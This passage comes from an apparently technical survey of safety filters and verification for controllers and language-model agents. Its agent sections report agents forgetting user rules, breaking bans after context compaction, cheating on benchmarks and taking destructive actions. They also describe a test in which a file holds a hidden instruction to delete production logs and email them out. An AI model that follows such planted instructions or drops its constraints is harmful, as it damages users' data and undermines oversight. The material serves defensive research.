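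The theory guarantees only that success stays possible, so a task policy that never initiates a jump can leave the robot on the starting side indefinitely. The guarantees also assume exact values, and Oh and colleagues note that they don't automatically carry over to learned values. The robot still failed in about 13% of episodes with the best filter.

### Whether a filter has to cost performance

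In the bumpy-ground test, successful crossings took more than twice as long with the gameplay filter as without it. This is only weak evidence for the common objection that filters prevent the agent from learning the best behaviour, because the task policy was a hand-written walking controller that took no account of the filter.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the loss is avoidable if the agent trains with the filter in place. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the agent receives the reward for the action it takes. A *perfect* filter replaces an action if and only if it could take the agent out of the feasible set.

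A perfect filter leaves every safe policy available, as Wu and colleagues also argue for their robot games, so the filtered agent can earn at least as much reward as the best safe policy. It can't earn more, because everything it does is safe. The maximum reward in the filtered environment therefore equals the reward of the best safe policy. If training finds a policy within ε of that maximum, the policy is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter keeps running.

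This also partly addresses the concern about chattering. An agent that loses reward whenever the filter interrupts it can learn to propose better actions, even without knowing that a filter exists. In Wu and colleagues' games, robots trained with the filter won more often than robots given it only after training, which fits this result.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The filter is perfect and doesn't change over time.
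- Every training episode starts in the feasible set.
- The environment's dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The training algorithm would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind.

It concerns the final policy, not how long training takes. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and by the end received at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

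The first condition is the hardest to meet. A filter that is too cautious limits the agent however long it trains. If the car must always be able to stop within three seconds, including one second of coasting, it can never hold a speed above 2 m/s. A filter that wrongly accepts some unsafe actions is worse, because training will favour those actions whenever they earn more reward.

A perfect filter also has to exist before training starts, which requires knowing the dynamics. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* instead builds the filter and the task policy together. It starts with recorded data, including any failures, and learns a model of the dynamics that estimates its own uncertainty. The filter is trained entirely inside this model to avoid both failures and regions where the model is unreliable. The filtered agent then collects new data, which expands the reliable region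 and allows the next filter to be less restrictive. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walker, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. The filter is safe in the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate.

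## Verifying a trained policy over many steps

A safety filter corrects a policy while it runs. Engineers can also check the policy before using it, by asking whether any run of k steps, or of any length, can violate the constraint. The policy π is now fixed, so only the starting state and the disturbances can vary:

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, π(x_t), d_t).

The policy is safe for k steps if g(x_t) ≥ 0 at every step up to k, for every allowed starting state and every allowed sequence of disturbances. One failing run disproves that the policy is safe, but a proof has to cover infinitely many runs.

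The pole from the section on games makes a small test case. Its tilt follows x' = 2x + u + d, corrections lie between −1 and 1, and the constraint is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose training has produced the policy

π(x) = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1),

which is a neural network with two neurons. It cancels the doubled tilt exactly when |x| ≤ 0.5 and otherwise corrects as hard as it can. With gusts of up to 0.4, this policy keeps the pole safe forever from any tilt of up to 0.6. From 0.61, the worst gusts take the tilt to 0.62, 0.64, 0.68, 0.76, 0.92 and then 1.24.

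### Unrolling the policy

*Bounded model checking* of a policy makes k copies of the network and the dynamics and feeds the state from each copy into the next. A solver then looks for a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that lead to a violation. The solver only needs to find one failing run because the policy determines the agent's actions. When engineers unroll a specification to look for conflicts, as in the section on shields, the solver has to consider every action the agent could take in response.

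If the verifier finds a violation, engineers can replay the run and see what went wrong. If it proves that there is none, the policy is safe for k steps but may fail at step k + 1. For the pole with starting tilts of up to 0.61, no violation is possible in the first five steps, but one is possible at the sixth.

Each copy of the network makes the problem harder because every neuron of the form max(0, z), called a *ReLU*, is either on or off, and the solver may have to try many combinations. A network with 100 such neurons has 5,000 on-off choices over 50 steps. Verifying even a single copy is NP-complete, although solvers can often rule out most combinations early.

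Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the limits of the first version of their tool, whiRL. It found violations in learned controllers for internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling. But it could prove important properties only under very strong assumptions, for example that every run ends after a few steps.

### Enclosing every run at once

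*Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of states instead of single runs. The first set, R_0, contains every allowed starting state. Each later set R_(t+1) must contain f(x, π(x), d) for every x in R_t and every allowed d. If none of the sets up to R_k contains a state that violates the constraint, every run is safe for k steps.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing the exact sets of reachable states is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics and neural networks. Tools therefore enclose these sets in simpler shapes, such as boxes, which also contain some states that no run can reach. A proof of safety remains valid because the shapes include every reachable state. But if a shape overlaps the violating states, the policy may still be safe.

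Bounding the network and the dynamics separately is one source of error. For the pole with |x| ≤ 0.6, the doubled tilt lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the network's output between −1 and 1, and the gust between −0.4 and 0.4. Adding the three ranges gives a tilt of up to 2.6, which raises a false alarm after one step, although the actual tilt stays within 0.6. The sum includes impossible cases, such as the network pushing a right-leaning pole further right. A tool can exclude these cases by recording how the network's output depends on the tilt, so that most of 2x and π(x) cancels.

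#### How the error grows

The boxes a verification tool computes can grow rapidly even when the system never moves its states apart. Suppose the starting states fill a square with sides of length 1, and each step rotates the square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool passes on this box instead of the rotated square, it must rotate the box at the next step and enclose it in a larger one.

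| Steps | Width of the true set | Width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 |

After ten steps, the box is 32 times too wide, although the true set is again an upright square of its original size. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*.

Dividing the motion into smaller steps makes the overestimate worse. A rotation of 4.5 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos 4.5° + sin 4.5°, or about 1.075. A hundred such steps turn the square by the same total angle as ten steps of 45 degrees but make the box about 1,400 times too wide. A controller that acts more often can therefore be harder to verify, even if it controls the system better.

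#### Smaller pieces and better shapes

*Splitting* divides the starting states into small boxes and follows each one separately. Each box still grows by a factor of 32 in ten steps, but it starts much smaller. If the unit square is divided into 10,000 boxes with sides of 0.01, each ends up 0.32 wide, and together they cover a region about 1.3 wide instead of 32. The same precision after 20 steps would take about ten million boxes, and the number rises much faster with more state variables.

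*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that can split the set of states in the middle of a run as well as at the start. In two tests with 96 pieces each, this made the volume of the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

Better shapes avoid some of the error. A *zonotope* is a shape built by adding line segments together. Rotating the segments rotates the whole shape, so a zonotope can follow the square exactly. A *Taylor model*, which describes the set with a polynomial and a range for the remaining error, suits curved sets better. However, disturbances add terms at every step, so the tool has to simplify the shape occasionally, which brings back some error.

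A tool can instead express the current state in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. It then combines the ten rotations before drawing a box, so the wrapping error cannot build up. CLIPPER does this with linear bounds for the nonlinear parts when its ordinary boxes are too loose. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models for both the controller and the dynamics. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward sets with sets computed backward.

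If R_(t+1) ever fits inside R_t, the policy is safe forever, because no later run can leave the sets found so far. In practice, the errors usually prevent this. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing system, describes this kind of verification as limited to finite horizons because its errors compound.

### Induction over several steps

A proof for runs of any length can use *k-induction*, which has two parts:

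1. No run from an allowed starting state violates the constraint in its first k states.
2. No sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, can continue to a violation.

Together these rule out every violation. The first violation in a run would have to come after at least k safe states, and the second part rules that out.

Suppose a system starts in state 1 and alternates between states 1 and 2. It also has a state 3 that leads to state 4, which leads to a failure. With k = 1, the proof fails because state 4 is safe but leads to the failure. With k = 2, it fails because states 3 and 4 form a safe sequence that leads to the failure. With k = 3, it succeeds because no state leads to state 3. If state 3 could also lead back to itself, the proof would fail for every k, even though the system never reaches state 3.

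The pole has the same difficulty. If it starts at a tilt of at most 0.6, it stays safe forever, but k-induction cannot prove |x| ≤ 1 for any k. A tilt very slightly above 0.6 can stay safe for k steps and then fail, and the second part of the proof doesn't exclude such tilts as starting points. Proving the stronger claim |x| ≤ 0.6 takes only one step, because the proof can then assume that the tilt is at most 0.6 before the step.

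Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL, along with a partly automatic search for such stronger claims. Their main example is Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One of its safety rules forbids slowing down when the connection is excellent.

The proof covers only the rule as the engineer encoded it. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) found that one of whiRL's published results on Aurora was wrong because of an incorrectly encoded property, and the whiRL team confirmed the mistake.

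Work on spacecraft docking shows that some policies are much easier to verify than others. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that learned controllers often flew in irregular spirals, which made it hard to find a property for an inductive proof. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) changed the training to make verification easier. They cut the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20 and started the spacecraft at most 5 m from its target instead of 150 m. They could then use k-induction to prove that the spacecraft would eventually dock. They also tried several reachability methods, but none gave a useful guarantee.

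### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* proves safety for all time with a single function B(x) that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every allowed starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 for every state that violates the constraint.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), d)) ≥ 0 for every allowed disturbance d.

Every run starts with B(x) ≥ 0, and the third condition preserves this at each step, so no run can reach a violation. The conditions for a barrier certificate must hold for the actions that a particular policy takes, whereas a control barrier function, which safety filters use, only requires that some suitable action exists.

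For the pole with starting tilts of up to 0.6, B(x) = 0.6 − |x| is a certificate. From a tilt of 0.6, the policy brings the pole to 0.2, and the worst gust returns it to 0.6. The function 0.7 − |x| fails the third condition because a tilt of 0.7 can grow to 0.8. An engineer who ignored the gusts by checking only d = 0 would accept 1 − |x| and wrongly conclude that the pole is safe from a tilt of 0.9.

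The check involves only one copy of the network and dynamics, however long the runs are. B is hard to find, though. A common approach is to train a second neural network as a candidate and use a verifier to search for states where the candidate violates a condition. The engineer adds those states to the training data and repeats the process until the verifier finds none. If the process never succeeds, the policy may still be safe, because a certificate may exist that the training didn't find.

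Mandal and colleagues report that this approach produced a docking controller that provably obeys its speed limit. *Vancomycert* describes another approach, VerSAILLE, which starts with a proof that a range of actions is safe in each state. It turns the proof into a condition on the network, and any network that meets the condition is safe for all time. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

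### Policies and environments that involve chance

When the policy or the environment is random, an engineer may want an upper bound on the probability of a violation instead of a guarantee that none can occur. *Probabilistic model checking* can calculate this bound for a system with finitely many states. For a neural policy with continuous states, the engineer first builds an *abstraction*, which groups similar states into regions and gives a range of probabilities for moving from each region to every other region. The calculation then assumes the worst values within these ranges.

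*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this idea to policies that choose their actions at random. It gives an upper bound on the true probability, provided the abstraction covers everything the policy and environment can do.

Large regions can make the bound useless. Suppose the risk of a violation ranges from 0.0001 to 0.001 per step within a region, and the agent spends 1,000 steps there. If it stays mostly in the safer part, its true risk is about 10%, but the abstraction gives a bound of 63%. Smaller regions give a tighter bound but take more computation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability and the construction of correct, useful abstractions among the open challenges.

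### What clean test runs can establish

Testing doesn't require equations for the environment, and the size of the network hardly matters. If a policy violates the constraint in a fraction p of runs, the probability that N independent runs are all free of violations is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 20 ≈ 3. After N runs without a violation, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/N, or 1% for 300 runs. If one of the N runs violates the constraint, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

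The bound applies only to the starting states and disturbances that the engineer sampled. If the pole starts at a tilt of 0.61 and the gusts are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.4 and 0.4, it fails in fewer than one run in ten million, so a million test runs would almost certainly show no failures. The bound of three failures per million would then be correct for random gusts, but six strong gusts in the same direction would still cause a violation.

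The runs also have to be as long as the period of interest and separate from any runs used to choose the policy. Suppose 100 policies each fail in 1% of runs. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so about five will pass. An engineer who picks one of these needs new runs to estimate its failure rate.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs to build approximate barrier certificates. They learn two boundaries, one stricter than the other, each with a stated confidence and tolerated violation rate. A generative network then produces states from the gap between the boundaries, and the agent trains on these states to narrow the gap.

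Their guarantee assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but it is the hardest part to justify if people or other agents may adapt to the policy.

### Searching for failures with an adversary

A trained adversary can find failures that random tests would almost never reach. For the pole at 0.61, an adversary only has to learn to push outward, and it will then cause a violation in its first run. Any failure it finds is conclusive if the simulator is accurate and the disturbances stay within their limits.

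If the adversary finds no failures, it may only have searched badly. The 3/N bound doesn't rule this out, because it would only limit how often this particular adversary succeeds. The gameplay filter, for example, did much worse against an adversary trained to beat it than against one trained only on the filter's fallback policy.

A sensible order is therefore to search for failures first and attempt a proof only if the search finds none. Several verification tools work this way. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If a run violates the constraint, CORA recomputes that run with reachable sets to check that the violation isn't a rounding error.

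### Results on neural-network controllers

The ARCH competition compares verification tools on simulated systems with neural-network controllers. Its latest report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026), covers four tools and 12 benchmark systems. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that a controller does its task within the constraints.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
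|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Drive a wheeled robot to a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Fly a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Pass an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Pass an obstacle, training on sets of states | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
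| Dock a spacecraft under a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results aren't directly comparable to those of the other three. For example, the other three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its specification, but immrax found that the same controller fails when it acts continuously.

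Tools often succeed only after splitting the starting states or reducing their range. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking the range of each of six variables to a hundredth, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. Balancing a pole on a cart was harder still, with 500 control steps in ten seconds. Only CORA produced a proof, and it covered less than 3% of the volume of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps made the tools' estimates too loose.

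The docking task has remained unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit. The starting conditions also leave very little room for error. The fastest allowed start is about 0.396 m/s, while the limit at the shortest starting distance is about 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% crosses the limit. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

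Training can make a policy much easier to verify. The two controllers for passing an obstacle have the same size and task, but CORA verified the one trained on sets of uncertain states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single states. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) includes verification in the training. Its method begins with a short horizon, trains on the states for which the proof fails, and then extends the horizon. It also keeps training on states that came close to a violation, so that the controller doesn't lose the safety it has gained.

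Most of these benchmarks have uncertain starting states but no opponent. The wheeled robot has a disturbance, but it never exceeds 0.0001. An aircraft collision-avoidance task is an exception, since the pilot can follow the system's advice with more or less acceleration. For one starting climb rate, the tools proved the aircraft safe when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together. Even this may not be the worst case, because the pilot's choice is based only on the next step.

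The tools also found faulty controllers quickly. JuliaReach simulated an airplane controller from one corner of its starting region and found a violation within seven control steps, in about two seconds. It found another in a double-pendulum controller in 0.4 seconds. Proving a different controller safe under a looser specification took 14 minutes.

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is faster than older tools that unroll the network and dynamics for an exact solver. In a simplified version of the wheeled-robot task with fixed time steps, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while one older tool took about 66 minutes and another about 4.5 hours. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because the set of states rotates as the robot turns, and CORA's zonotopes rotate with it while CLIPPER's boxes do not. CLIPPER completed ten of the 12 tasks in this version of the benchmark and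 CORA completed eight, but neither could verify the quadrotor or docking task.

Sasaki and colleagues note that all the competition's controllers have fewer than about a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. The largest system has 12 state variables, a third as many as the four-legged robots in the previous sections. The tools could solve mostly the same tasks as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

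### Certifying a policy under false readings

These proofs assume that the controller sees the true state, but an attacker may alter its camera images. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate how large a change to the images a driving policy can withstand. Their policy has one network that estimates the positions of other cars from an image and another that chooses an action based on those positions. For a given limit ε on the change to each image, the method works as follows:

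1. Calculate the range of positions that an altered image could make the first network report.
2. Find every action that the second network might choose for positions in this range.
3. Simulate each of these actions and repeat the first two steps from the resulting states, until the horizon.
4. If no branch contains an unsafe state, certify ε and try a larger value.

With five possible actions, a full search would have to cover about 30 billion sequences of 15 steps. But a small change to an image usually doesn't change the policy's choice, so most branches never arise. In simulated traffic, the method explored less than 0.01% of the possible tree for ten steps and less than 0.001% for 15.

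Policies trained with no adversarial training, or with a standard form of it, received no meaningful certificate. The best balance between reward and certified safety came from training that used provable bounds on the networks' outputs and penalised errors in the estimated positions.

The certificate covers one known starting state and at most 15 steps in these experiments. It assumes a deterministic environment and an accurate simulator. The calculation can stop at any time and return the largest ε certified so far, so a car could repeat it while driving.

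### Long-term certificates with hidden variables

Some dangers depend on something the controller never observes, such as a child behind a parked bus. Recorded data can then be misleading. Suppose a child is about to step out in 10% of cases, and a car that keeps its speed will always hit the child. Human drivers who can see the child keep their speed in only 1% of those cases, and always keep it when there is no child. In the recordings, keeping speed leads to a collision about 0.1% of the time. A controller that can't see the child and always keeps its speed would hit the child in 10% of cases.

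Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, address this with methods from causal reinforcement learning, which corrects for hidden influences on recorded decisions. They define the long-term safe probability

Ψ(x, t) = Pr(every state from step t to step H is safe, given that x_t = x),

under a given policy, where H is the last step. They turn this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by giving a reward of 1 at the end of a run that stayed safe and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals Ψ, and a causal method can estimate it from the recordings.

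The certificate restricts the controller's actions so that the long-term safe probability Ψ stays at or above 1 − ε. An action that makes a later collision unavoidable lowers Ψ immediately, even if the next state is still safe. Jing and Nakahira prove that under suitable starting conditions the controller always has an action that meets the requirement.

At each step, the guarantee covers only violations from that step on. If a violation is permanent, like a crash, the guarantee also limits the risk for the whole run. If the system can recover, violations can happen at different times in different runs, and the share of runs with at least one violation can exceed ε.

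The theory also assumes that, once the visible state is known, the hidden variable doesn't depend on its own past. A child who stays behind the bus for several seconds breaks this assumption unless something visible, such as the bus itself, contains all the relevant information. Many hidden dangers persist, so the assumption excludes some of the cases where a long-term certificate would be most useful.

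## Software agents built on language models

A *language model* is a neural network that generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it issue *tool calls*, which are commands that other software carries out, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. The software returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next call.

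In the terms used so far, the tool call is the action and the tool's reply is the disturbance. The state consists of the transcript of everything the agent has read and written, and the software environment, including files, databases and accounts. *AgentBoundary* (2026) models this as a partially observed process, because the agent sees only what the tools return.

Software agents can take irreversible actions, even though software has no momentum. An agent cannot unsend a delivered email or restore a database that has no backup. It can also lose its safety margin long before any harm occurs. If it deletes the only backup, the data is still intact, but a single faulty command can then destroy it permanently.

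### Rules from many turns earlier

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still obey a safety rule that the user stated much earlier. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages about Kyoto's literature, Bauhaus architecture and other harmless subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. Nobody attacks the agent or withdraws the rule. If the agent deletes the file without a backup, the run counts as an unsafe completion.

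The benchmark has 103 scenarios covering areas such as email, finance and files. Each has four versions (412 in total) that differ in conversation length and in whether the final request repeats the rule. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely, averaged over five runs.

| Conversation | Final request repeats the rule | Rule appears only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
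| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Trouble arose only when a long conversation was combined with an unrepeated rule. In 11.5% of the long pairs, GPT-5.5 did the task safely when the request repeated the rule and unsafely when it did not. The rate for six other models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens, far less than GPT-5.5 can read at once, so the rule was still in the text the model received. Shen and colleagues also prove that such a risk, if it persists, accumulates like any other per-step risk.

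A check on the single call "delete this file" could have prevented the harm, but only if its input had included the rule and whether a backup existed. The remedy is to add the missing history to the state, as with the machine that overheats when its average speed is too high.

Shen and colleagues' defence, STAR-Guard, applies a user's lasting rules to later requests in two layers. When the user states such a rule, a language model stores it along with the situations it applies to. When a later request matches, the first layer adds the rule to that request. The second layer is an ordinary program that checks each proposed call against the rule and either blocks it or performs the missing step first. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and its rate of safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. On Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, unsafe completions fell from 31.1% to 1.9%. The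 first layer alone reduced them to 4.3% and the second alone to 2.1%.

The zero rate for GPT-5.5 comes from 515 runs of only 103 scenarios, so a true rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. Every rule in the benchmark has the form "do A before B", one of the two forms the program can check.

### Rules lost in summaries

A long task can produce more text than the model can read at once. The software around the model then replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, a step called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule is no longer in the agent's input.

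Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did so while the rule was visible. After their context was compacted into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Five of the models were studied more closely. They never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. Copying the rule back into the context after every compaction returned the violation rate to zero and took about 47 tokens.

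Summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to finish its task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries of real programming sessions dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In one of their benchmarks, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, and by the tenth about two were missing. However, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the lost rules don't explain why they began.

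Prohibitions can also lose their effect even when nothing has been summarized. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. The model always followed instructions that required an action, so an operator who monitored only those instructions would not notice the decline.

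Newer models have related problems. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested agents that keep notes between sessions. In all four comparisons, GPT-5.6 took unsafe actions more often when it had notes from harmless sessions, such as a note about a permission the user had given. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is better at taking in new requests without losing earlier constraints. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions. Both findings are the developer's own, and the second concerns destructive actions in general rather than forgotten constraints.

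### A certificate that outlasts the model

Companies replace their language models every few months, so a proof about one model soon becomes useless. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, instead certify a filter between the model and its tools. The certificate limits the probability of irreversible harm during a task of at most T calls, whichever model makes them:

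1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write access" and "the user has confirmed". Their values form the abstract state x. Some states count as harmful, and no action leads out of them.
2. The engineer lists the types of tool call and the states each could lead to. One action, "halt", hands control to a person and always ends the task safely.
3. Software estimates the probability of each result from recorded runs. It uses a number of observations, n, that the engineer fixed before looking at the data.
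4. Around each estimate it puts a *confidence set*, C(x, u), which contains every set of probabilities that the data cannot rule out. If a call has fewer than n observations, the set allows any probabilities over the listed results.
5. It then works backward from the end of the task, assuming the worst permitted call and the worst probabilities at every step.

Let W_k(x) be the resulting bound on the probability of harm within k more calls. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after a halt. In every other state W_0(x) = 0, and

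W_k(x) = max over permitted u of max over p in C(x, u) of sum over x' of p(x') W_(k−1)(x').

If the bound W_T at the starting state exceeds the risk budget, the software forbids one action in one state and recalculates. It repeats this until the bound is within the budget. This always succeeds because, at worst, the filter permits only "halt", which has no risk. The software tries to leave enough actions available to complete the task.

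The size of the confidence set is

β = √[(2/n) × ln((2^m − 2) × R / δ)],

where m is the number of possible results of the call, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the sets is wrong. The worst case moves up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous. With n = 10,000, m = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2%. If harm is on the list of possible results, a call that has never caused it in 10,000 uses therefore still counts as a 2% risk. Ten such calls count as 19%.

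Baheri and Wei first tested the method in a grid world with known probabilities. The certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They then built a small file system in which an agent should get confirmation before changing a production file. The 4,000 recorded runs came from a well-behaved script and contained no harm. One filter treated the estimated probabilities as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm every time. The robust filter blocked the untried calls that could lead to harm, and the adversary failed.

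Finally, they ran seven controllers behind the robust filter: the script, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the script and the three models at the less random setting.

| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
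|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in its 150 episodes (1,050 in total). At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 2% for each controller and 0.29% for their average. The 3B model did better with the filter because it repeatedly tried to change permissions too early. When the filter blocked this and prompted the model again, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

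### How far the assumptions hold

Once the listed facts and the call are known, the rest of the transcript must not help predict the result. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the previous state still improves the prediction. The test found no problem with the full list of facts, but when they removed the fact about confirmation, it flagged four of seven state-action pairs. The test can show that a list is inadequate but cannot prove that it is complete. Small omissions can also add up over a task. If the rest of the transcript can shift 4 percentage points of probability between results, the bound for a ten-call task can rise by 40 points.

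A list can easily omit a fact that a rule depends on. For the backup rule in Shen and colleagues' scenario, the engineer would have to think to include "a backup of this file exists". Otherwise, the certificate would treat deleting a file with a backup and deleting one without as the same action in the same state.

**The possible results of each call must be known.** Listing too many results only makes the filter more cautious, but leaving one out invalidates the guarantee. For example, saving a file may also trigger a script that publishes it. If this never happened during the recorded runs, they won't show it.

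**Stopping must always be safe.** If halting is safe in every state where no harm has occurred yet, there are no doomed states, so the constraint set and the feasible set are the same. The backward calculation is then needed only to keep the total risk within the budget. This assumption is reasonable for an agent editing files that nobody else uses. It fails if the agent is halfway through moving a database, or if a payment will go out at midnight unless someone cancels it.

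**The environment must not adapt to the agent.** A file system responds to a command the same way whichever model sends it, but a person negotiating with the agent may respond differently to different models. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a simulated attacker adapts its messages to the agent's replies. When the conversation limit rose from four turns to ten, the unsafe rate in one category of long-horizon failures rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Probabilities estimated from ordinary users would not apply to such an attacker.

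The certificate also holds for large models if these assumptions are true. But the tests used only small models, and a more capable model is probably more likely to find a way to cause harm that the engineer's facts don't describe.

### Steering back instead of refusing

Developers usually call a filter on a language model a *guardrail*. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that many guardrails judge one step at a time. Most respond to danger by refusing to act. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) notes that refusing to steer a fast car toward safety can cause a crash. Its guardrail, ReGuard, uses a small language model trained to estimate the safety value of each action from a text description of the situation. When the value is too low, ReGuard replaces the action with the one it rates safest. Training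 uses the discounted update from 2019, so the model can also give a positive value to states from which failure is unavoidable.

In a simulated driving task, ReGuard on its own reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the car's exact position did only slightly better, reaching the goal in 85.2% and failing in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal time to reason, succeeded in 39.5%.

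Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it controlled the whole run. The pair barely improved the success rate of the models it protected, because the one-step warning often came too late for the policy to recover.

The shopping task has a similar trap but involves no physics. An agent must bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item uses up a move the agent may need for an expensive one, but doing nothing also leads to failure. ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five.

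ReGuard often overestimates its ability to recover. In the driving task, it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. It also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action and a safety rule that stays the same after training.

### Predicting violations from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also describes the state with yes-or-no facts, but it models the agent and its environment together. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often each state follows another, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. It intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. Because the model describes one agent's behavior, a different agent needs new recordings. Even when the probability is low, a better policy might still stay safe from the same state.

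One example is a household robot that must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, but the robot has to head back early enough to return within the limit. The table shows results for simulated household tasks, with interventions whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 90%.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
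|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 2.60% | 10.42% |

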